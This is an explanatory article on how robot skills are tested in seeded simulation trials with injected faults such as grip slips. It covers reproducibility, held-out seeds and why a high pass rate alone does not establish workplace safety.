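# Certifying a robot skill from seeded simulation trials, and why a high success rate does not establish safety

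## Robot skills, digital twins and what a pass rate is asked to show

Simulation-based testing checks a robot's behaviour on a computer before, or instead of, testing it on the machine. A developer runs one behaviour hundreds of times in a virtual copy of the workplace, varying the conditions between runs and sometimes deliberately causing a malfunction, and counts how many runs end as they should. The developer then uses the count as part of the case for letting the robot do the real job.

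Both parts of the method come from older engineering practice. Programmers run automatic tests after every change to their code, and testers have long used fault injection, which means deliberately causing a malfunction to see how a system responds. This is harder with robots, partly because a robot that goes wrong can hurt someone. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a software project's tests usually come with the code, while for a physical task somebody has to build the test, pay for every run and decide what counts as success.

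### Skills, policies and twins

A robot skill is a behaviour with a start, an end and a checkable result, such as picking up a part and placing it on a bench. Li and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean a piece of validated experience that a robot system stores for reuse. In their account, a candidate skill usually has to pass an acceptance test before it is stored.

Either a program or a learned policy can carry out a skill. Li and colleagues give the example of a household robot told to put a moka pot on a stove. A program might find the pot in the camera image, estimate its position, choose a grasp on the handle, lift the pot, move it above the burner, lower it and release it. A programmer can read those steps and change one line.

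A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, and it is often a neural network trained on demonstrations. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, tested one that takes in three camera streams and 14 numbers describing the robot's joints, and outputs a series of joint-position commands of 14 numbers each. Nobody can tell from such a network's weights what the arm will do when a part is oily, so someone has to run the policy to find out.

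Whether it is a program or a policy, the skill works in a loop: the sensors measure the scene, the skill picks an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed scene. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and its contact with the gripper uncertain. They give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the motion may have come too late, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which.

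A simulator is software that computes how a scene unfolds, including where the robot arm goes, what it touches and whether a part slides. A digital twin is a simulation built to match one particular robot, its workplace and the objects it handles. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code) build a digital twin from recordings of a real workstation. The agent started with models of the robot and the objects, then adjusted the objects' positions and the contact parameters until a recorded motion, replayed in the twin, matched the real camera footage. This fitting makes the twin specific to that workstation, but the recordings limit its accuracy, and a twin that reproduces ordinary lifts well may still simulate a slipping part incorrectly.

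### Why developers test in simulation

Real trials are slow because someone has to wait for the robot to finish, record the result and put the objects back before the next attempt. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. With 25 trials, a single failure changes the pass rate by four percentage points.

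Real trials were also limited in a much larger study at the Toyota Research Institute. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The team planned 200 for each combination in simulation.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) lists control over the starting arrangement, quick resets and safer testing at scale among the advantages of simulation. Safety matters most when the tester wants to observe failures. Liu and colleagues explored failures in their twin partly because doing so on hardware risks damaging objects. Li and colleagues mention an evaluation in which researchers stopped the real-robot tests after unsafe actions had damaged the equipment. The argument is stronger when people are nearby, because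 no responsible tester would make a gripper lose hold of a metal part above a worker's hands to see what the arm does next. Tian and colleagues chose digital twins so they could inject faults without exposing physical robots to the hazards.

All of this assumes that the simulation resembles the robot. According to *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test can stand in for a real one only to the extent that performance in simulation reflects performance on the robot. A simulation can meet this condition for one measurement but not for another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that simulated and real success rates rose and fell together across three policies, but simulated and real rates of safety violation showed no association.

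### Two meanings of "certify"

People who present such counts sometimes say that the trials "certify" the skill. The word has both a statistical meaning and a legal or institutional one, and readers can easily mistake the first for the second.

Certifying a skill in the statistical sense means stating, for example, that its failure rate is below 3%, using a method that gives a wrong limit no more than 5% of the time. This limit is called a confidence bound, and anyone who applies the same method to the same trial results will get the same figure. Researchers also use "certify" freely in a related mathematical sense. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), for instance, uses the term without vouching for any machine. It derives "certificates" that limit how far a chosen policy can fall short of the best candidate, and describes a procedure that "certifies" the elimination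 of a candidate only on real outcomes held back for the purpose.

In the other sense, certification is approval. A person or organisation examines a machine against set requirements, concludes that it meets them, and takes responsibility for that judgement. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), calls the process for demonstrating whether a machine meets the essential health and safety requirements a conformity assessment. Organisations officially appointed to carry it out are called notified bodies. The requirements cover much more than whether one skill works, including emergency stops, power cuts and unexpected starts. One point that needs particular attention is that the machine must not drop or eject a piece it is holding.

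A confidence bound can be part of the evidence for an approval but cannot replace the approval, because someone has to define "failure" before the calculation and decide afterwards whether a 3% failure rate is tolerable.

### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

Here, a failure is a trial in which the skill does not do its job. Hazard, harm and risk are terms from safety engineering. The European Commission's draft annexes to the machinery law define a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health" (reproduced in EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2021)202*, 2021). Harm is the injury or damage itself. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be.

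A robot arm can fail its task without harming anyone, for example by freezing with the part still in its tray. It can also complete the task and create a hazard, for example by swinging quickly through the space where a worker leans before placing the part correctly. The risk from that motion depends on who is nearby. It is low beside an empty bench at night and much higher beside two people assembling parts at noon.

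A pass rate reflects how many trials fail but not how severe the failures are. Setting a part down two centimetres off target lowers the rate as much as throwing it across the room. Gao and colleagues describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits, so someone must state those limits before the description can be applied.

### The procedure in five steps

The details vary between laboratories, but the test comes down to five steps.

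1. State the claim. The developer writes down which skill is under test, on which robot, with which objects and faults, and what result would be good enough. This has to happen before the results come in, or the claim can drift towards whatever the trials happened to show. Tian and colleagues fix every test, its settings and its place in the order in advance, and they do not let an early failure change the tests that follow.

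2. Draw the seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, so that the same random choices can come up again. In a seeded trial, recorded seeds fix the random choices, such as where the part lies at the start. The seeds should be new to the skill. When He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Real*, had a system learn skills in simulation, they judged each proposed change on 25 runs whose seeds had played no role in training.

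3. Run the trials, some of them with faults. Tian and colleagues' faults include changing an object's friction, overriding a command to the gripper and delaying one arm. Trials without faults show how the skill does on an ordinary day.

4. Judge each run. A success check, usually automatic, decides whether the task was complete at the end. A separate check looks for safety violations, meaning breaches of a stated safety rule at any point along the way. One check cannot do the work of the other: Tian and colleagues recorded 82 valid runs that completed the task and broke a safety rule as well.

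5. Compare the count with the threshold. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of trials, and the skill either reaches the required level or falls short.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, use a version of this procedure to decide what a robot-programming system may learn from its own attempts. A language model writes a control program, the program runs from a set of seeds $S$, and its success rate is

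$$s = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\sigma \in S} \mathrm{succ}(\sigma),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of seeds and $\mathrm{succ}(\sigma)$ is 1 if the simulator finds the task complete in the run with seed $\sigma$, and 0 if it does not. On their main benchmark there are 15 seeds. The program must succeed on at least 8 before any lesson drawn from it can enter the shared library, and a second agent must also manage to reproduce the lesson from its description.

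A pass threshold of eight out of 15, or 53%, is reasonable for a library of programming hints, where a bad entry leads to some wasted attempts later. It would be far too low for a machine that moves metal parts around people. The meaning of "passed" therefore depends on the claim in step one.

A skill that passes in simulation must also be tested on a real robot. He and colleagues froze their skills after training and tried them on a real arm, with 20 trials for each of four tasks. Average completion was 78.75%, which is far above the 27.50% for the same system without the skills but still well short of what a factory would need.

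### The bench example

In an invented example, a robot arm picks up 1 kg metal parts and places them on a bench where people work. Its developer runs 500 seeded trials in a digital twin of the arm, the bench and the parts. The developer injects no fault in 400 of the trials, and 396 of those pass. In the other 100, the developer makes the part slip in the gripper, and 84 pass. A separate safety check, which examines how the arm moved and ignores where the part ended up, finds dangerous motion in 3 of the slip trials. Two of those 3 count as passes because they met the success check.

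| Trials | Number | Passes | Pass rate | Dangerous arm motion | Dangerous and counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 400 | 396 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Injected slip | 100 | 84 | 84% | 3 | 2 |
| All | 500 | 480 | 96% | 3 | 2 |

Once installed, the robot would make 1,000 lifts a day. If real lifts failed as often as the trials did, 40 would fail each day, most of them perhaps causing nothing worse than a misplaced part. But the developer chose to make one trial in five a slip trial, and nobody has measured how often a real grasp slips on this bench.

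The developer now reports that the skill passed 96% of 500 trials, a fifth of which included a deliberate fault. A production manager could conclude that the skill works, and a safety officer could conclude that people may stand next to the arm. The figure is correct, but both have to make decisions based on it, so they need to know which conclusions it supports.

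## How a seeded trial is run and what the seed controls

Each of the 500 bench trials begins with a reset. The simulator clears the last scene, returns the arm to its starting position and uses random numbers to choose where the new part lies in its tray. Some test programs then wait for the objects to settle. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and kept the arm at rest for 15 steps before the policy took over.

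From then on, the simulator computes the effect of the policy's actions in short time slices. In *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, each slice lasts 4 milliseconds and one action covers tens of slices. The trial ends when the success check passes or the time runs out, so the time limit can affect the result. According to *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), RoboTwin sets a different limit for each task. *ROBOGATE* (2026) allows 15 seconds for any trial, so a robot that would have placed the part at 16 seconds fails.

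### What a seed can fix

A random number generator calculates a list of numbers from its seed, and the simulator uses them to set up the scene. For example, if the first number is 0.62 and the tray is 10 cm wide, the part might lie 6.2 cm from the left edge.

On the bench, the developer could put these choices under the control of seeds:

| Random choice | What it changes on the bench | When the program draws it | Seed |
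|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | Where the part lies in the tray | At reset | Scene |
| Friction and mass | How oily the part is, and a few grams either side of 1 kg | At reset | Scene |
| Lighting and camera angle | Shadows and glare on the metal | At reset | Scene |
| Sensor noise | Speckle in the camera picture | At every image | Scene |
| The policy's own sampling | Which of several reasonable motions the arm makes | At every decision | Policy |
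| Moment of the fault | When during the lift the part slips | Before the lift | Fault |

A test's settings determine which of these it varies. The *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* guide for ManiSkill, a popular simulator, lists object shapes, positions and textures among the things that can change at reset. *ROBOGATE* also varies friction, object size, obstacles, brightness and camera angle. According to *PriorVLA* (2026), RoboTwin's Hard mode varies the background, clutter, lighting and table height, while its Easy mode varies none of them. Running more seeds in Easy mode therefore would not test how a policy handles changes in lighting.

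Running more seeds cannot reveal the effect of changing a value that the simulator holds constant. In one RoboTwin task, for example, the robot puts a 10-gram can into a basket. When Zhou and colleagues increased the can's weight to 100 grams, the policy's passes rose from 67 to 86 out of 90.

The policy's own random sampling is easy to overlook because it is separate from the scene. Many learned policies make each decision by starting from random numbers and refining them into a motion over several steps, so two runs from an identical scene can begin with slightly different movements. *SeGo-WAM* (2026) reports a model seed and a scene seed separately, so readers can see that both were controlled.

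### Separate seeds and matched comparisons

Suppose the bench test drew all its random numbers from one generator. The developer then changes the policy so that it makes one more decision on the way to the part. That decision uses some of the random numbers, so every later draw comes from further along the sequence, and the part now slips half a second later than before. If the result changes, the developer cannot tell whether the new policy or the later slip caused it.

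Separate seeds prevent this. The result of a trial can be written as

$$y = f(s_{\text{scene}},\, s_{\text{policy}},\, s_{\text{fault}},\, e),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the three $s$ terms are the seeds, and $e$ stands for everything they leave open, such as the software version and the processor. The developer can now change one term and hold the others still. Running a scene with and without the slip shows what the slip did. Running one scene and one slip with ten policy seeds shows how much of the result was luck. *RoboInF* (2026) applies the idea to appearance, with a separate stream of random numbers for textures and lights, so that a clear and a visually altered version of a trial start from the same physical scene.

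Researchers use the same seeds across policies or conditions to make comparisons fair. *Encoded but Not in Control* kept the simulator seeds the same and changed only the instruction, swapping a noun in one condition and substituting a random sentence in another. *PerturBot* (2026) compared training methods on the same starting scenes.

Suppose the developer changes how the robot responds to a slip and reruns the same 100 slip trials. The old version passed 84 and the new one passes 90. If the new version passes six trials that the old one failed and fails none that the old one passed, it is probably better. If the two versions were equally good, each changed result would be as likely to go one way as the other, and all six would favour the new version only once in 64 times. If the new version instead passes 12 trials that the old one failed and fails six that the old one passed, the net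 gain is still six, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 12% of the time. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

The developer should therefore keep the result for every seed. Published papers mostly give an average, as *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found when checking claims of record scores. On LIBERO, those averages were enough to show statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims.

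### The same seed can give a different result

A matched comparison works best when a seed produces the same result each time, but often it does not. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts both its actions and video of what will happen next, on RoboTwin more than once. Two of the runs had 675 seeds in common on 40 of the tasks. The results agreed on 629 of those seeds and differed on 46, or about 7%.

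Much of the agreement on 93% of seeds could arise by chance. LingBot-VA passed 91% of its trials across the whole benchmark. Two unrelated lists of results with that pass rate would match on about 83% of seeds, because most entries in both would be passes.

Results on the can-and-basket task varied much more between runs. Zhou and colleagues ran it three times, scoring 30 seeds each time. Of the 37 different seeds used, 15 passed in some runs and failed in others. The runs gave 23, 24 and 20 passes, so a developer who ran the test once could have reported a success rate as low as 67% or as high as 80%.

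Averages over many tasks tend to be steadier because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated its simulated tests on three graphics cards of the same model, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues distinguish four standards of repeatability. The strictest requires every number in the simulation to match. The next requires each trial to have the same verdict, and the third requires only the same total. The loosest, which they adopt for their own claims, requires a documented procedure and a total that differs by no more than ordinary sampling error.

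### Why repeats differ

One cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic common on graphics processors, 16,777,216 plus 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s first, then the large number, gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts that it computes in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can vary.

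Such differences stay tiny until objects touch. When a can lands on a basket's rim, a slight difference in its position can determine whether it falls in or out.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, looked for this effect by rolling a simulated steel ball into a stack of 27 small cubes. They fixed the seeds, turned off all deliberate randomness, ran 16 copies side by side and repeated the whole run ten times. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the cubes in one copy ended up on average more than 4 cm, twice the width of a cube, from the matching cubes in another, but repeating the whole run in both simulators gave the same set of results. Genesis and MJX showed no variation between copies or between runs, and MuJoCo Warp showed both. In some simulators, the outcome of a trial can therefore depend on which parallel copy it runs in. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to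 the order of arithmetic and its effect on contacts, though they tested only one contact scene on one computer.

Whether a trial can be reproduced also depends on the hardware and software version. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, rigid objects behave identically from run to run on the same hardware and version, but results can vary on different hardware. Cloth and other soft objects are not guaranteed to behave identically even on the same hardware and version.

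The evidence suggests that the RoboTwin disagreements came mainly from the policy's own sampling. Zhou and colleagues recorded the commands sent to the robot's joints, then rebuilt each scene from its seed and replayed the same commands. The simulation matched the recording exactly for all 96 failed trials in their main check (2.42 million physics steps) and for 25 trials on a second machine. RoboTwin's physics was therefore generally repeatable given the same commands, although three replays from another task drifted from their recordings.

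LingBot-VA sampled its actions without a fixed seed, so its commands did not repeat in the original runs. Zhou and colleagues replayed 21 failed can trials up to one second before the first sign of faulty contact physics, then handed control back to the policy. Ten now passed. The physics and the starting state were the same, so small differences in the last second of motion were enough to change the result. This is consistent with contact magnifying small differences, and it doesn't require any rounding error in the physics.

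The audit cannot measure how much each cause contributed. The two passes that shared 675 seeds also ran on different graphics processors and software versions, so some of the 46 disagreements may come from those changes.

A seed does not always control everything it is supposed to. The LIBERO version in the audit positions its fixtures with an unseeded random number generator, so the same seed can produce different scenes. Zhou and colleagues had to restore the recorded fixture positions before they could replay a trial.

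The bench developer should therefore store each trial's motor commands as well as its seeds. If the safety officer wants to watch one of the two dangerous passes again, rerunning its seeds might produce an ordinary lift. Replaying the recorded commands would show the original motion, provided that the replay starts from the reset, because PhysX, the physics engine behind RoboTwin, cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching.

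### Seeds that never enter the count

Before scoring a policy on a seed, RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration, a fixed program that uses the objects' exact positions. If the demonstration fails, RoboTwin skips that seed and tries another, until it has enough seeds.

RoboTwin skips a seed when its script can't solve the scene, because a scene in which the object lies out of reach can't be used to judge the policy. But the resulting pass rate describes only the scenes that the script could solve. In the audit, RoboTwin skipped a seed 968 times for 2,060 scored trials, which is almost a third of all its attempts. Several tasks had no skips, while the task of putting an object in a cabinet had 272 for 40 scored trials.

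LingBot-VA passed 1,870 of the 2,060 scored trials, or 90.8%. If it had also faced the skipped scenes, its pass rate would have been between 62% (failing all of them) and 94% (passing all of them). The 90.8% figure doesn't narrow that range.

Some of the skipped scenes were solvable. In the can task, the demonstration ran into faulty contact physics on 16 of the 22 skipped seeds. The demonstration can also pass on a seed in one run and fail on it in the next, so two evaluations that start from the same list of seeds may score different scenes. A fair matched comparison has to drop the seeds that only one evaluation scored.

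*RoboInF* filters its scenes in a similar way, keeping one only if its scripted expert can carry out every version of the instruction, but it reports the fraction it kept for each task. This fraction matters because if a script cannot pick up parts that lie hard against the side of the tray, filtering removes those cases from the test, but the real robot will still encounter them.

### Development seeds and held-out seeds

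A developer who watches a skill fail, fixes it and reruns the same seeds will eventually get a good score on them, but some of the improvement may come from fitting the program to those scenes. The usual remedy is to divide the seeds into development seeds, which are used to find and fix problems, and held-out seeds, which stay unused until the end. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule with a system in which language models write and repair robot programs. The search for a better program uses only the development seeds, and the finished program then runs on the held-out seeds. If the bench developer adjusted the arm's response while studying the 100 slip trials, those seeds became development seeds, and 84% is no longer an independent result.

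Held-out seeds use the same generator as the rest, so they cannot test conditions that it never produces. Jiang and colleagues drew fresh starting positions for LIBERO from its usual generator, and success rates changed by less than one percentage point. The official test for another benchmark, CALVIN, always starts the blocks in the same poses. When they varied the poses within the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. New seeds would not have exposed this weakness unless the generator also varied the starting poses.

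Sun and colleagues use both development and held-out seeds in Skeptic, their extension of ASPIRE. Skeptic admits a repair to its library only if it succeeds on at least 8 of 15 development seeds and a second agent can reproduce it. ASPIRE required only the reproduction, which let in a false claim. A program failed on all 15 seeds to put a bottle in a basket, and the agent concluded that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not be placed there. The second agent followed the description, also failed, and judged the conclusion sound. The conclusion went into the library, the agent on the next task relied on it, and that task failed on all 50 held-out seeds. In both of Skeptic's full runs, however, a program placed the same bottle on every held-out seed. Skeptic's rule would have kept the claim out because its source program had never worked. A separate service counts the successes from the run records,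 so the agents do not score their own programs.

Sun and colleagues then measured success on 50 held-out seeds for each of 80 tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with altered positions and instructions. With the same language model, success rose from 63.4% under ASPIRE to 78.3% under Skeptic. On seven tasks from a second benchmark, Robosuite, where the passing threshold was 14 of 25 development seeds, success rose from 35.3% to 47.0%.

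The admission rule does not deserve all the credit, since Skeptic also gives the agent a log of what each action physically did. Sun and colleagues separated the two on 60 of the LIBERO-Pro tasks:

| Version | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| ASPIRE | 70.1% |
| With the admission rule only | 81.3% |
| With the log only | 80.8% |
| With both (Skeptic) | 86.9% |

Tasks that scored below 80% on the held-out seeds got a second attempt with the full library, so the held-out results affected which programs the agents rewrote. Reusing seeds this way can inflate a score. But both systems were allowed these second attempts, and Skeptic already led on first attempts, with 80.2% to ASPIRE's 61.3%.

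The rule is lenient, but it works well for choosing useful skills. A program that succeeds in only 40% of scenes would pass on 8 or more of 15 fresh seeds about one time in five, and more often if the agent had tuned it on those seeds. Still, agents marked one of the stored grasps as useful in 23 later attempts and misleading in 2.

Sun and colleagues do not claim that the rule establishes safety, and it could not, because it counts how often the simulator's success check passes and does not measure how the arm moved.

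## How a slipping grasp and other faults are injected

In 100 of the 500 bench trials, the part slips in the gripper. A developer can simulate a slip in several ways that test different things, so the 84% pass rate in those trials depends partly on the method chosen.

### What holds a part in a gripper

A two-fingered gripper squeezes a part from the sides, and the friction this creates carries the weight. Friction can resist a sideways force only up to a limit, which is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together, as *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) explains. The part stays put as long as

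$$\mu N \ge m(g + a),$$

where $N$ is the total force with which the fingers press, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction (a number for how well the two surfaces grip each other), $m$ is the part's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the arm's upward acceleration.

A 1 kg part weighs 9.8 newtons. If the part is clean and its friction coefficient is 0.5, the fingers must press with 19.6 newtons to hold it still, and with 23.6 newtons while the arm accelerates upward at 2 metres per second squared. An oily part with a coefficient of 0.2 needs 49 newtons even at rest. A gripper set to 30 newtons would hold the clean part and drop the oily one.

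A gripper cannot always squeeze harder without damaging the object, so *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) pairs the minimum force with a maximum. The two limits are close together for raw tofu and far apart for a metal part.

A slip also takes time. According to *FORTE* (2025), it typically starts in one area of the contact while the rest still sticks, and the whole surface slides only later. A robot that senses the early stage may be able to tighten its grip. In *FORTH* (2026), a controller that reacts to slip recovered in all 160 trials with disturbances lasting 5 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 145 for a controller that knew the object's true mass and friction and 68 for a constant grip force. If the simulator had released the object completely in a single time step, there would have been no early stage to react to.

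### Ways to make the part slip

Lowering the friction between the fingers and the part represents oil, dust or a worn finger pad. The simulator then calculates from the forces whether the part slips, so a smooth lift may succeed where a jerky one fails. In *FIRMGrasp*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) shook objects held by a simulated robot hand, using grasps that a standard calculation had rated highly. The hand kept hold 93% to 96% of the time with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but 32% to 41% of the time with a coefficient of 0.2.

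The right friction coefficient is hard to choose because published tables give a range for each pair of materials. The object's shape matters too. When Enwerem and colleagues recalculated grasps at the slippery end of an assumed range, 5% of the grasps on a sphere were no longer secure, compared with 86% on a mustard bottle. Their method assumes rigid objects, so it doesn't cover parts that deform under the fingers.

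The choice of simulator also affects whether a part slips. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated arm grasped a cube, a ball and a bottle and shook them hard. The arm kept hold in all 90 trials with the paper's own physics engine, but often dropped the object with versions of MuJoCo, a widely used engine. MuJoCo models contacts as slightly soft, which its documentation justifies by saying that all physical materials deform a little. The perfect score does not show that the paper's engine is more realistic, since a real gripper might also drop a bottle shaken that hard.

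Some simulated grasps barely depend on friction because the program attaches the object to the gripper with a constraint once the fingers close. The developer can cause a slip at any moment by weakening or removing the constraint. This simulates a sudden loss of hold but not its cause, so the object comes loose however gently the arm moves. While a rigid constraint is in place, rough handling cannot shake the object free. *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026) instead left a simulated kitchen knife held only by friction, so a large enough force from the cutting could knock it out of the grip.

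Another option is to change the gripper's movement. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) turned successful demonstrations into failures by closing the gripper late, closing it too weakly or forcing it open. *AHA* (2024) loosened the grip while the arm was carrying the object. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) introduced FailBench, a simulation framework for studying the consequences of failures. Its faults include a grip that weakens gradually and a gripper that suddenly sticks open, and each can be temporary or permanent.

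Similar faults occur on real robots. *RoboMIND* (2024) includes early release and dropped objects among its nine categories of failure in real tests. But a gripper that opens too soon represents a faulty command or mechanism and releases the part cleanly, whereas a slippery part can drag, twist or catch on one finger.

Opening the fingers does not always release the part in simulation. On RoboLab, another set of simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues flagged 179 of 4,800 trials because an object kept moving with an open gripper. In 10 of the 20 flagged clips they watched, the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. If this happened after an injected early release, the robot could carry the part to the bench and appear to have survived the fault.

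The developer can also increase the load without changing the grip. Enwerem and colleagues lifted objects and pulled them sideways with increasing force, measured in multiples of the object's weight, until they slipped. This shows how much force a grasp can withstand, which a single pass or fail result would not show. On the bench, a sideways pull could represent a part that catches on the edge of its tray. It would not show how well the skill works with oil, because the surfaces stay the same.

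A test that records only whether the gripper held or dropped the part misses smaller slips. *Grasp to Act* (2026) measures how far an object shifts and turns in the hand. One trained policy kept hold of a simulated hammer in every trial, but the hammer still slipped by an average of 0.93 cm and about 4 degrees. A robot might still be able to set a metal part on a bench after it has turned by 4 degrees, but the part might not fit into its slot.

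### Alpha: four faults in 150 trials

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, used fault injection in a small, single-author study. A simulated arm had to pick up a red block and place it in a marked zone. In separate trials, the arm's planner was either Llama-3, a language model that wrote its plan as structured text, or a fixed script that read the block's exact position. Each planner ran 75 trials, and each trial was paired with one from the other planner that used the same seed and fault settings.

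| Condition | What the fault does | Script | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensor lag | Gives the planner an outdated view of the scene | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Grip slip | Weakens or removes the constraint holding the block | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Unreachable target | Shifts the commanded positions out of reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Corrupted plan | Damages the text of the plan | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
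| Lag and slip together | Combines the two faults | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The script succeeded in 48 trials and Llama-3 in 33. The entire difference comes from trials with corrupted plans, but the script never turned its plan into text, so this fault could not affect it. Its 15 passes in those trials therefore don't measure how well it would handle a corrupted plan.

Joy tested each of the four faults at three intensities, with five trials per planner at each. For grip slip, the intensity $I$ sets the chance that the block comes loose during a lift:

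$$P_{\text{slip}} = 0.10 + 0.85\,I.$$

Both planners had the same results:

| Intensity | Slip chance from the formula | Slips | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 38% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.66 | 66% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 1.00 | 95% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Joy also lists slip chances of 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%, which do not match the formula at these intensities but would at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Five trials per setting are too few to determine which values the program used. For the 60% success rate, Joy gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88%.

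Every trial with a slip failed and every trial without one passed. The block slipped on the same seeds with both planners, so the second set of trials added no new slip draws. The success rate fell from 60% to 20% because the program made the block slip more often. This does not show that the robot coped worse with stronger slips, since neither planner could pick the block up again after any slip.

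The unreachable-target trials had even less variety. At each intensity, all five of a planner's trials left the block at the same distance from the goal. The block's position, the shift and the physics were all fixed, so changing the seed had no effect, and five trials provided no more information than one.

Joy's safety monitor recorded no incidents in the slip trials. It checked for contact forces above 3,000 newtons and for blocks leaving a set volume, and a block that falls back onto the table meets neither condition.

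### Checking that the fault happened as intended

Joy found that drawing the slip chance at every simulation step made a slip certain, whatever the chosen probability. If the chance of a slip is $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one slip in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Alpha's simulator runs 240 steps a second, so a 1% chance of a slip at each step gives a $1 - 0.99^{240}$, or about 91%, chance of a slip within one second. At 38% per step, the chance exceeds 99% after ten steps.

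Joy fixed this by drawing once per lift. A developer who wants the slip to be possible at any moment can still draw at every step, but needs a much smaller chance per step, about 0.2% for a 38% chance over a one-second lift. If the developer then doubled the number of steps per second without lowering the chance per step, the chance over the lift would rise to about 62%.

The sensor delay, by contrast, was shorter than requested. Joy requested delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.50 seconds, but the program had recorded only half a second of the scene by the time the planner read it, so every trial had a delay of 0.5 seconds. The outdated view put the block 2.5 cm too high, which was within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 cm, and all 30 trials passed. Someone who saw only the requested settings might conclude that the robot could tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds, but no trial tested a delay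 that long.

Plan corruption may have happened more often than intended. At the lowest intensity, Joy's formula gives a 46% chance of corruption, but all five Llama-3 plans failed. Independent corruption at that rate would affect all five plans only about once in fifty such sets.

The bench developer should record both the fault requested and the fault that occurred. For a slip, that means logging when the part began to slide against the fingers, how far it slid and whether it left the gripper. If the arm never picked the part up, no slip occurred, and counting that run as a failure to handle a slip would hide a problem with the grasp.

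### Slips that nobody injected

Parts can also slip when the developer has not injected a fault. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded such slips in *HexaShell*, where a language model controlled simulated robots by writing short programs. They ran 34 RoboDojo tasks 30 times each, first without task-specific guidance and then with about a page of written advice per task. They call each page a skill, though it is text for the model to read and does not itself control the robot.

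| Run | Trials with a slip | Success with a slip | Success without a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stored skills | 289 of 1,019 | 28% | 80% |
| With stored skills | 153 of 1,020 | 46% | 91% |

In HexaShell, the gap in success between trials with and without a slip was 52 percentage points when the robot had no stored skills and 45 when it had them. On the bench, an injected slip lowers the pass rate by 15 points, from 99% to 84%. The bench slip may be easier to recover from, but the HexaShell gap also reflects which tasks produced the slips. With stored skills, 82 failed trials included a slip, and 68 of them came from six tasks. If those tasks were harder in other ways, some of these trials would have failed even without a slip. The bench avoids this problem by comparing matched trials with and without an injected slip.

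Unprovoked slips are still useful because they show how objects come loose. During development of a HexaShell task in which the robot had to put tools into a toolbox, the hammer and wrench slipped in 46 of 48 grasps and the tape measure in 1 of 12. A long tool gripped near its middle turned between the fingertips as the arm rose, then slid out. Most slips came within the first six steps of a movement. Simulating a slip by removing a constraint at a random point in the lift would reproduce neither the turning nor the concentration of slips early in a movement.

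### From the test's pass rate to success in use

A pass rate under an injected fault estimates how often the skill succeeds when that fault occurs. The bench skill passed 84% of its slip trials, but the production manager cannot infer from that figure how often parts will slip.

To estimate overall success, the developer can divide all lifts into separate conditions, including one for lifts with no fault. Each successful lift belongs to exactly one condition, so the overall success rate is the sum of the successful shares:

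$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_f P(f \text{ and success}) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{success}\mid f).$$

Here $P(f)$ is how often condition $f$ occurs and $P(\text{success}\mid f)$ is the success rate under that condition. A lift with both a slip and a sensor delay needs its own condition, or the sum would count it twice.

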